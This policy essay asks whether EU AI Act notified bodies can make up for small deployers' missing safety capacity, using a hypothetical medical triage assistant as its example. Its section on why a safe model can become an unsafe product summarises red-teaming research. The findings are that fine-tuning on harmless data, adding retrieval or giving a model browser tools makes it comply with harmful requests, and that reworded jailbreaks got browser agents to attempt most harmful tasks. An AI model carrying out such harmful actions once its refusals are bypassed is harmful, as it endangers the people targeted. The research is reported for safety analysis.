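# Can third-party conformity assessors supply the safety capacity that downstream AI deployers lack?

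## What do conformity assessors do, and what capacity is missing?

Conformity assessment is how a company shows that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. In the European Union, many companies carry it out alone. For riskier products, such as ventilators and infusion pumps, the company must bring in a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under a particular EU law. Notified bodies are usually private and paid by the applicant. The AI Act, which EU lawmakers passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, extends this arrangement to AI systems. One proposal is for these assessors to make up for the safety work that small companies cannot do themselves when they build on somebody else's AI model.

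A hypothetical company of ten people sells a triage assistant. Patients type in their symptoms, and the assistant recommends staying at home, booking an appointment or going straight to the emergency department. The company pays a much larger firm for access to the language model and builds the integration around it, which consists of the written instructions, a database of medical sources, the chat window and a procedure for passing worrying cases to a nurse. The team has tried the assistant on a few dozen cases and liked the answers.

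Finding out whether it is safe takes much more work. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of test the company would need, run on OpenAI's consumer health tool. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions across 21 medical fields, and three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was, using 85 guideline citations. The team then ran each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down, and collected 960 responses. The tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 52% of its responses to clear emergencies.

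That figure rests on only four case descriptions from two scenarios (an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool missed nothing in 128 responses. A small team checking its own assistant would probably start with stroke and anaphylaxis, and might well stop before finding the failures.

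### The EU product-safety model

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have tried to keep technical detail out of product laws and to state only the "essential requirements", the results that a product must achieve. The AI Act likewise requires a high-risk AI system, meaning one in a listed sensitive use or a safety-related part of a regulated product, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The wording comes from Article 15 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Before anyone can test a triage assistant against this requirement, someone has to decide how many missed emergencies in a hundred are too many, and how to count them.

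Harmonised standards are supposed to fill that gap. The European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and following them is voluntary. If a company follows them, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standards cover. Otherwise, the company must show, usually to a third party, that its own solution satisfies the law.

When lawmakers write a product law, they choose from eight assessment procedures, labelled A to H. Under A, the manufacturer does every check itself. Under B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product. Under H, the notified body assesses the company's quality management system, the documented procedures by which the company designs, makes and monitors what it sells. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, trace the Act's procedure for outside assessment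 to a stricter variant of H, in which the notified body also examines the design. Only some high-risk systems have to go through this outside assessment.

Once the product has passed, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on it. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, and a notified body's identification number appears beside it only if that body took part in the production phase. A CE marking without a number may therefore mean that no outside body checked the product. National market surveillance authorities then check goods already on sale, and can order a withdrawal or recall and penalise the company.

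Each member state has at least one notifying authority, which examines candidate assessors, designates the competent ones for particular types of product and supervises them afterwards. Under the AI Act, the Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the candidate has no accreditation certificate. The provider normally chooses its own assessor from the designated bodies and pays it.

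Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation Body, note that scholars have criticised letting a private body judge a company with which it has a contract. Lawmakers have responded with impartiality rules. Annex VII of the European Union's medical device regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), forbids tying assessors' pay to the results of their assessments. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of all the member states, also warns in its guidance *Questions and answers* (2025) about bonuses that indirectly track the average result.

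The triage company remains responsible for its product throughout, and a certificate does not relieve it of its duty to comply. A notified body must carry liability insurance for its own assessment work, unless the member state takes on that liability.

### Provider, deployer, or both

Duties under the AI Act depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The firm that made the underlying language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, and has separate duties. "Downstream firm", which has no legal meaning, is a convenient term for any company that builds on or uses another firm's model, whatever its role under the Act.

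The ten-person company could be a provider, a deployer or both. If it sells the assistant to clinics under its own brand, it is the provider and the clinics are deployers. If it runs a telephone advice line and uses the assistant only there, it has put the system into service for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer. If it drops its own software and subscribes to a finished triage product, it is only a deployer.

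A company that adapts a general chatbot for triage becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, assuming the new use is high-risk, and takes on all the duties of that role. The same applies to a firm that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The chatbot's original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use may be enough to meet that condition, in which case a small company would have to fulfill its new duties without the original provider's help.

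### Five parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity is whatever keeps a system safe in practice. It has five parts, and the triage company could be short of any of them.

Testers first need to know the risks, because people seldom test for failures they haven't thought of. In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool's response mentioned the asthma patient's rising carbon dioxide but dismissed it, partly because the patient still spoke in full sentences. It takes a clinician to recognise that as a pattern worth testing for. Few people would guess that normal laboratory results could stop the tool's suicide-crisis banner from appearing. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the prompt also included these results.

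Downstream deployers most obviously lack staff and tools for testing. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, wrote 50 case descriptions for urological emergencies alone. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, could evaluate several language models on 39,375 patients because they work in a university emergency department. Sending prompts to a model costs little, but a deployer would struggle to get doctors' time and real patient records.

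The company also needs to know what the model's maker has learned about its failures, how the maker tested it, and when a new version will replace it. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get, though the supplier's trade secrets remain protected. A ten-person customer may not be able to negotiate for much.

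The company has some power to change the system. It can rewrite the instructions, or add a fixed rule that sends every asthmatic whose inhaler has stopped working to the emergency department, but it cannot retrain the model. It can always switch the assistant off, and a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

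The remaining part is monitoring in use. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that sees a serious risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested their tool at a single point in time and warn that an update may change its behaviour, so a good result is limited evidence of how the tool will behave months later. Logs also leave a gap, because the company may never learn what happened to the patients who matter most, those whom the assistant wrongly told to stay at home.

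### Checking the work and doing it

A notified body does very little of this for the company. It reads the risk analysis, the test plan and the results, and decides whether they are good enough. It may not accept the company's test results without scrutiny, and it has to run further tests where the procedure calls for them. But it mostly works on material the company produced. If nobody at the triage company thought of asthma, that material won't cover it. A sharp assessor may notice the omission, but the company then has to do the missing work.

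The certification of Prof. Valmed shows how the work is divided. The tool helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment by searching a database of validated medical sources, and it was the first language-model tool for clinical decisions to gain EU certification in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class of medical device. According to *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from VDE, the German technology organisation involved, VDE's consultants drew up a roadmap to certification and helped to create the quality management system and the technical documentation. A testing centre that VDE had founded with the state of Hesse developed and tested the software. A notified body then certified the result, a step that heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* notes is mandatory in that class. The consultants and the testing centre had supplied most of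 the missing capacity before the tool was certified.

Notified bodies may not act as consultants to the companies they assess, even if asked. Under the European Union's medical device regulation, a notified body may not advise a manufacturer, its suppliers or its competitors on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices it assesses, or have links to an organisation that does. An assessor who used to work for a client, or advised it, may not work on that client's files for three years. Article 31 of the AI Act has a shorter rule, under which notified bodies, their managers and their assessors may not do anything that might compromise their independence of judgement, consultancy in particular. These rules prevent assessors from judging their own work, such as a test plan they wrote for the company.

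The ban on consultancy is broad in practice. The Medical Device Coordination Group says a notified body may discuss "what needs to be fulfilled" but not "how to fulfill" it. A notified body therefore cannot do a gap analysis, a readiness check or a trial review of mock-up files before a manufacturer applies. Internal audits and training for a single client also count as consultancy. A notified body may still hold a "structured dialogue" about timetables, fees, documents and applicable standards, and offer general training that is open to the public. Ana Matos Machado, a clinical reviewer at the notified body TÜV SÜD, said at a 2025 conference that companies can have early conversations with the US regulator, the FDA, that a notified body cannot legally offer, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

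Once it has applied, the triage company could ask the assessor whether its clinical data are sufficient, but it could not ask the assessor to design a sufficient set. It could learn from the assessor's objections why its evidence falls short, but only after it has built the product and filed the application. Article 31 of the AI Act also lacks the MDR's explicit permission for exchanges of technical information and regulatory guidance, so assessors of AI systems may be more cautious about such exchanges until someone issues guidance permitting them.

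There is a decent argument that none of this matters much, because companies build or buy capacity when they know an outsider will assess them. TORTUS, which sells a language-model system certified as a medical device in Britain, describes this effect in *How we operate as a Class IIa device*. It reports that it had to define performance before it could measure it, then build the instruments for measuring it, and maintain both for as long as the product is in use. In the lowest device class, it says, the manufacturer essentially vouches for its own product. Prof. Valmed also fits the argument, since it brought in VDE to get certified.

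Both accounts come from companies that have something to sell and that completed the process. Firms that gave up partway are unlikely to publish accounts of it, and neither account shows what the company would have done if it had not expected an assessment. The pressure of an upcoming assessment also works best on things a company can pay for, such as clinicians, test cases and monitoring software. It does less to secure access to the model or control over it, which depend largely on the model's maker.

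A company short of money also has a cheaper option, which is to change its system's stated purpose. Much of a system's legal treatment depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions and sales material. The triage company could delete the word "triage" and sell its system as a health information service. Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that tools with disclaimers against diagnosis and treatment still serve as triage tools for the millions of people who consult them.

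## When does the EU AI Act require an outside assessor?

A product's stated purpose largely determines who has to check the product. The rules are in Article 43 of the AI Act, which EU lawmakers partly rewrote in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

For nearly all the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, providers assess their own systems. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment, and the provider follows the procedure set out in that law.

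### Hiring, credit, education and other listed uses

Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. In every area except biometrics, the provider uses internal control, a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (Article 43(2), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text). The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and planned monitoring match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database. A company that sells software for marking exams, scoring loan applicants or filtering CVs therefore judges its own compliance.

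Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and performs a limited task, such as carrying out a narrow procedure, improving work a person has already finished, or preparing material for someone else's assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning, but nobody has to approve it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. This should rule out most tools that score individuals.

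In the recitals to the original Act, lawmakers observed that existing certifiers' experience was in product safety and concluded that outside assessment of other AI systems should stay limited at first. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses later. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of assessors is a legal reason for not requiring them.

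### Biometric systems

The biometric entry covers remote identification (such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database), sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. It excludes systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

The provider of a listed biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. The Commission can adopt common specifications when standards are late or inadequate. The provider must use a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it applied a standard only in part, or if it did not apply common specifications that were available. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, a notified body is required only for the restricted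 part.

Oddly, a supplier must use a notified body only when there are no agreed technical standards for assessing the system. Once a complete set of standards exists, a supplier that follows it can avoid outside assessment permanently. In July 2026, lawmakers were still citing the delay in the standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

Providers can usually choose their notified body, but if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

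One further exception applies to systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for general-purpose models. Under Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. It also supervises systems that are, or are built into, the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf. The Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly.

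Hardly any small company will go through this procedure. Where one company made both the model and the system, Article 75 leaves regulated products to national authorities, and most listed uses need no third-party assessment. The remaining cases are almost all biometric, such as a large developer selling emotion recognition built on its own model. A small supplier might qualify if a very large platform integrated the supplier's biometric system. The procedure is still interesting because the Commission assigns the notified body, although the provider pays that body directly.

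### AI in regulated products

Section A of Annex I lists the product laws that apply alongside the AI Act, including those on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. Under Article 43(3), the provider of a high-risk AI system in one of these products follows the assessment procedure in that product's law. The assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and include a review of the quality management system. If the product already needed a notified body, the same body can usually check the AI requirements too, though it will eventually need to be designated under the AI Act.

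Under the amended article, manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system as a safety component". For example, a toymaker that follows harmonised standards for all the safety requirements can assess its own toy. If the toy contains a high-risk AI system, the toymaker keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Until those standards or specifications exist, a toymaker whose toy contains such a system has to go to a notified body.

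The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users, improves performance or makes a product more convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Lawmakers moved machinery out of this regime and into Section B of the annex in July 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to Section B products, so the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the Act's rules on the system itself, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list does not include the Act's duties for deployers, so a factory running an AI-controlled machine will probably not have those duties.

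Medical devices were nearly moved to Section B too. In December 2025, the Commission proposed the move as part of a wider reform of the MDR and its sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics, the IVDR. Amendments under discussion in two parliamentary committees would have done the same through the Omnibus. The campaign group Health Action International opposed the plan in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), warning that AI devices would keep their high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The industry's trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), wanted the AI requirements implemented through the device regulations alone, and complained that industrial AI had been exempted after pressure from Germany while medical devices had not.

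On 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed to keep medical devices in Section A. As a compromise, they let the Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

The separate MDR reform could still reverse this outcome. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely kept the Commission's proposal. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its *Medizinprodukte* makes a similar complaint about independent checks in the member states' position. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from such checks, so they have a reason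 to object, but the warning suggests that the exemption is still under consideration. For now, the reform is not law, and medical devices remain fully under the Act.

The reform's less conspicuous change to software classification could matter more to small software companies. According to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a summary of the proposal by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, almost no medical software falls into class I, the lowest risk class, under the current rules. Class I software generally needs no notified body. The Commission's proposal would make class I the starting point for software used in diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, with higher classes for listed situations.

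A tool that dropped into class I would no longer need an outside assessor. It would therefore also lose the AI Act's product-based high-risk status, which applies only to products that need a third-party assessment. It is unclear how many tools would drop. Gleiss Lutz thinks the exceptions are worded so broadly that software might return to class IIa, which requires a notified body, merely because people use it in "non-serious situations".

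### Dates, and systems already on sale

The high-risk rules, including the duties of deployers, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission first proposed a conditional trigger, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. According to a recital in the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before that date may go on selling the same type and model without further certification as long as the design stays the same. The exemption also frees deployers of these systems from the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their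 design stays the same.

The exemption gives providers a good reason to launch before the deadline, but it may not last long for a product built on another company's language model, because that company will eventually retire the version the product uses. The original Act's recitals treat a significant change of design as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older system may never have had an assessment under the Act, so its provider would find it hard to argue that its assessment had planned for a new model. The provider could still claim that swapping the model did not affect compliance, and it would be the first to judge that claim.

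### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company that only uses AI can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Article 25(1) lists the ways this happens:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, though it may agree by contract that somebody else will carry out the duties.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A bank might do this by connecting its credit-scoring system to a new source of data that the provider never planned for, if the change affects the system's accuracy. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the bank keeps it for its own use.
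- It gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, as the triage company would by adapting a general chatbot.

The company's new duties include the conformity assessment. For most listed uses, the company carries out the assessment itself through internal control, so it takes on much more work without getting an outside check.

Article 26 gives ordinary deployers a shorter list of duties. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If a system with a listed use makes or supports decisions about people, the deployer must inform those people.

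Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only for three kinds of deployers of systems with listed uses: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one the provider has carried out. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but they don't need its approval to start.

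Notified bodies do not check how deployers use an AI system. If a provider's instructions call for a trained nurse to review every recommendation, a notified body can examine whether that safeguard is sensible on paper, but it does not visit clinics to see whether the nurse has time to do it. A market surveillance authority could look into that, probably after a complaint or an accident.

### Four downstream firms

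Of the four companies below, one is certain to meet an outside assessor, one might, and two almost certainly will not.

A clinic that uses a certified diagnostic tool is a deployer. A notified body has assessed the manufacturer and its tool, but not how the clinic uses it. From 2 August 2028, the clinic will have to meet the duties in Article 26, unless the tool was on the market before then and its design has not changed significantly. Even a public clinic usually doesn't have to do a fundamental rights assessment, because Article 27 covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

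If the clinic fine-tunes the tool on its own patient records, or starts using it for a disease that the instructions don't mention, that could be a substantial modification. The clinic would then be the provider of a medical AI system that needs a new assessment. However, the MDR lets health institutions make devices for their own use without a notified body under certain conditions, which the proposed reform would loosen.

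**A start-up that sells a diagnostic tool built on a language model** is the tool's provider. Software that helps to diagnose patients is a medical device, normally in class IIa or above, so the start-up already needs a notified body, regardless of the AI Act. From August 2028, the notified body will also have to check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same procedure. The start-up can postpone this additional check if it gets the tool certified and on sale before then and doesn't change the design. According to the reform proposal, in a document from the Council of the EU, Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized.

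The triage assistant from the previous section may also fall under Annex III, which lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure, so the triage company would go to its medical device assessor. Article 113 sets different starting dates for the two categories and has no rule for a system that belongs to both, so a cautious company would work towards December 2027. If the MDR reform moved the assistant into class I, it could still be high-risk as a triage system, but its provider would then assess it without an outside assessor.

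An employer with a dozen staff pastes 80 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. The Act lists ranking job applicants as a high-risk use, and it almost certainly counts as profiling, which rules out the exemption in Article 6(3). The roles would be clear if the employer had bought a recruitment tool instead. The vendor would be the provider and would have assessed its own product, and the employer would be a deployer.

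When an employer uses a general chatbot for a purpose listed in Annex III, Article 25(1) is better read as making the employer a provider. This requires that the employer has "modified the intended purpose" of the system. One could argue that it has not, because the provider's own documents define that purpose and the employer has only used the chatbot in a way the provider did not intend. But then the chatbot would not be high-risk, and the employer would not even have a deployer's duties for high-risk systems, although Annex III covers that use.

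On that reading, the employer has to carry out its own conformity assessment. It would need a risk management system, test results and technical documentation for a system built around a model it knows very little about. The amended Act provides for a simplified documentation form and a lighter quality management system for small companies, which would help a little. I suspect few employers of this size will realise that these rules apply to them. No notified body is involved on either reading.

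A face-recognition supplier needs no notified body under Article 43(1) if its product only checks that the person at the door matches the photo on their badge, because that use is outside the biometric entry in Annex III. A product that picks out faces in a shopping centre and compares them with a database is remote biometric identification. From 2 December 2027, a supplier launching such a system must use a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications, in which case it can choose to assess itself. If no such standards or specifications are available by then, every new supplier will need an outside assessor. A supplier that sells to the police under the notified-body procedure cannot choose its assessor, because the market surveillance authority carries out the assessment.

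## What do small firms lack when they build on a foundation model?

Most small firms that use AI are more like the employer with 80 CVs than the triage company. They subscribe to a ready-made product that runs on a foundation model, which is a large, general-purpose model that another company trained. They spend little on the product, and the person who typed the question judges the answer.

### Skills, money and checking

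Some of the best evidence comes from two large government-funded surveys in Britain, where the AI Act does not apply. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025, excluding health and education. Only 16% of the firms used AI. Among those that used it to generate text, 71% had bought a ready-made system, and 14% had built one or adapted existing software. Of all firms, 60% named limited skills or knowledge as a current or past barrier to adopting AI. "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own," said someone at a retailer with fewer than ten staff.

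Firms using or planning to use AI spent little on it in 2024. The median was £2,000 among those that named a sum. This figure must exclude the 31% that reported spending nothing, since including them would bring the median below £1,000. For the triage company, £2,000 would probably buy two or three days of a doctor's time.

Of the firms using AI, 84% said that people put at least some work into checking or correcting its output, and only 2% said nobody did. But in DSIT's 100 longer interviews, only a few firms had a set procedure, usually a checklist. Normally the person who had used the tool decided whether its answer was right. That is fine for a blog post, whose author knows the subject, but it would not catch a triage assistant that is right about strokes and wrong about asthma, because nobody reading one answer at a time would see the pattern.

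For the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Among those using AI, 56% of firms with 250 or more employees had a formal written policy on it, compared with 17% of firms with 10 to 49 employees and 8% of those with fewer than ten. Of the firms that had heard of any official guidance on AI rules, 19% found it clear.

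Small firms in other countries are in much the same position. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* reports a representative survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries, conducted in late 2024. A third or fewer of the firms using generative AI were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal issues. Among users that had experienced a skill gap, 39% said that AI had helped to fill it. But a firm that uses AI because none of its staff can do the work may also have nobody who can check it.

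The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* is newer but weaker evidence. It surveyed 2,018 firms in 12 countries between late 2025 and early 2026. The organisers reached the firms through online platforms, so they were more digitally mature than average, according to Inc. Arabia. Even so, 76% of the AI users counted as novices and 46% of all the firms had little or no digital security, according to Entnerd's *OECD Study*.

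According to a widely repeated Eurostat figure, reported by AI World, 70.3% of EU firms that considered AI but decided against it cited a lack of skills. This group is only 11.1% of the firms Eurostat covers, so the shortage stopped about 8% of all covered firms, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. The statistic also excludes firms with fewer than ten people. Many firms with the same shortage presumably went ahead. In Germany, a third of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026). A quarter of those users used it to automate workflows or decisions.

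These surveys are much more informative about firms that use AI than about firms that build products on it. Most respondents use AI to write emails and marketing copy, which doesn't require a test plan. The ten-person triage company is unusual and probably has more technical skill than the average respondent. None of the figures measures how many companies like it run a proper set of test cases before launch, which is the number that would matter most here.

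Since February 2025, the AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The July 2026 amendments relaxed this requirement, and the European Union gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason. Firms now need only "take measures to support" that understanding, and nobody has to reach a particular level.

### Why a safe model can become an unsafe product

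A model's maker tests the model alone or inside its own chatbot. The customer then changes what goes into the model, what the model can do and who reads the answers. Researchers have measured how each of these changes affects safety, mostly on models that are now a few generations old. The percentages will have changed since, so the gap between the two conditions in each experiment is more useful than the percentages themselves.

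Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a company's own examples, such as past conversations with patients. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless instructions and tested them with 330 harmful ones. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which anyone can download, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was available only through OpenAI's service. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar decline in safety in two small models after training on school maths problems, sentiment labels and computer code.

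*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that training on 100 harmless examples can badly damage a model's safety, and notes that toxicity filters cannot catch such examples because they contain nothing toxic. The damage depends heavily on which examples are used. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson selected the 100 harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones. After training on these, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. A small firm's own data will usually be closer to a random selection.

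Few small firms do any of this. In the UK government's survey, 6% of businesses using AI had used data to develop, train or improve an AI or automated decision system, and 2% of sole traders had. The experiments also measure whether a model will help with something harmful, but a triage company faces a greater risk from a wrong answer to a legitimate request.

With retrieval, the company's software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model. The triage assistant does this with its medical sources. Companies use retrieval to make answers more accurate. An, Zhang and Dredze, in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), put more than 5,000 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieved passages. Eight of the models gave more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from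 0.3% to 9.2%. Models gave unsafe answers even when the passages were harmless. A company that added retrieval and then tested only for accuracy would miss any increase in unsafe answers.

System instructions, which a company writes and the model receives before every conversation, can make a product safer. For a 2025 article in *Communications Medicine*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. They counted how often six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail. The models did so in 66% of responses on average, and in 44% when an added instruction told them to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%.

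A few sentences of instruction more than halved one model's error rate, and a company that didn't think to add them would have launched the worse version. The instruction helped some models more than others, so a company that switches models can't assume that its carefully tuned instructions will still work as well, and would have to measure again.

Connected tools let a model act, for example by filling in a form or sending an email. Kumar, Lau and colleagues, in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024), gave models control of a web browser and asked for 100 harmful actions. Models that refused such requests in an ordinary chat often carried them out in the browser. When people reworded the requests to get round refusals, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. The lower count for o1-preview suggests that a better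 model helps, although 63 is still far too many. These were deliberate attacks by skilled people, and an appointment-booking tool gives an attacker much less to work with than a whole browser.

The experiment most relevant to the triage company tested the same models with and without human users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each of 1,298 people in Britain one of ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some worked with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People working with the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer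 than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Participants left out details that mattered, and they did not always pick up on the model's correct suggestions. Feeding complete case descriptions to a model, the cheap and obvious test for a small company, would have missed nearly all of these problems. Finding them requires ordinary people as participants, a control group and someone who knows how to run a trial.

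### What the supplier must hand over

The law gives the customer some claim on what the model's maker knows. Which claim depends on what the customer bought.

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, as the triage company does. The documentation must let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the size and format of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data, but not test results. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though makers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027. Makers of free and open-source models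 are exempt unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI for the Commission in 2025. Companies that sign it promise to publish a contact point for customers' information requests. They also promise to answer, normally within 14 days, when a customer needs more than the standard documents to understand the model or comply with the Act. When the Code came out, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain these promises.

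A company that only uses a finished product gets nothing under Article 53(1)(b), because it isn't integrating a model. It has to rely on the product provider's instructions.

In July 2026, lawmakers strengthened Article 25, which concerns high-risk systems. The changes came out of negotiations with Parliament and the member states, since the European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), had left the article alone. Paragraph 2 covers a company that adapts a general chatbot for a high-risk use. The chatbot's original provider already had to cooperate, share necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The amendment also requires the provider to disclose failure modes and requires the documentation to be good enough for the company to assess whether its system complies with the Act. It also adds the phrase "targeted technical access". Providers can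 still opt out by clearly ruling out high-risk use.

Paragraph 4 applies to the triage company. It requires a written agreement between supplier and provider that covers whatever the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amended text explicitly names AI models among the supplies covered. The paragraph has no opt-out for suppliers that bar high-risk use.

Breaking either rule can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The original list of offences that carry this fine did not include Article 25. For small and medium-sized firms, and now for slightly larger ones too, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Both rules take effect with the rest of the high-risk rules, so the triage company cannot rely on them until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission also has to write guidelines on Article 25, which should clarify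 some of its vague wording.

### A small customer with remote access

The triage company has no lawyers, and the model's maker has many customers who all accept the same terms. The maker is unlikely to negotiate with each of them and will more probably write one annex for high-risk uses and offer it to everyone. This might benefit the smallest customers, since a standard annex written under threat of a fine could contain more than a ten-person company could negotiate on its own.

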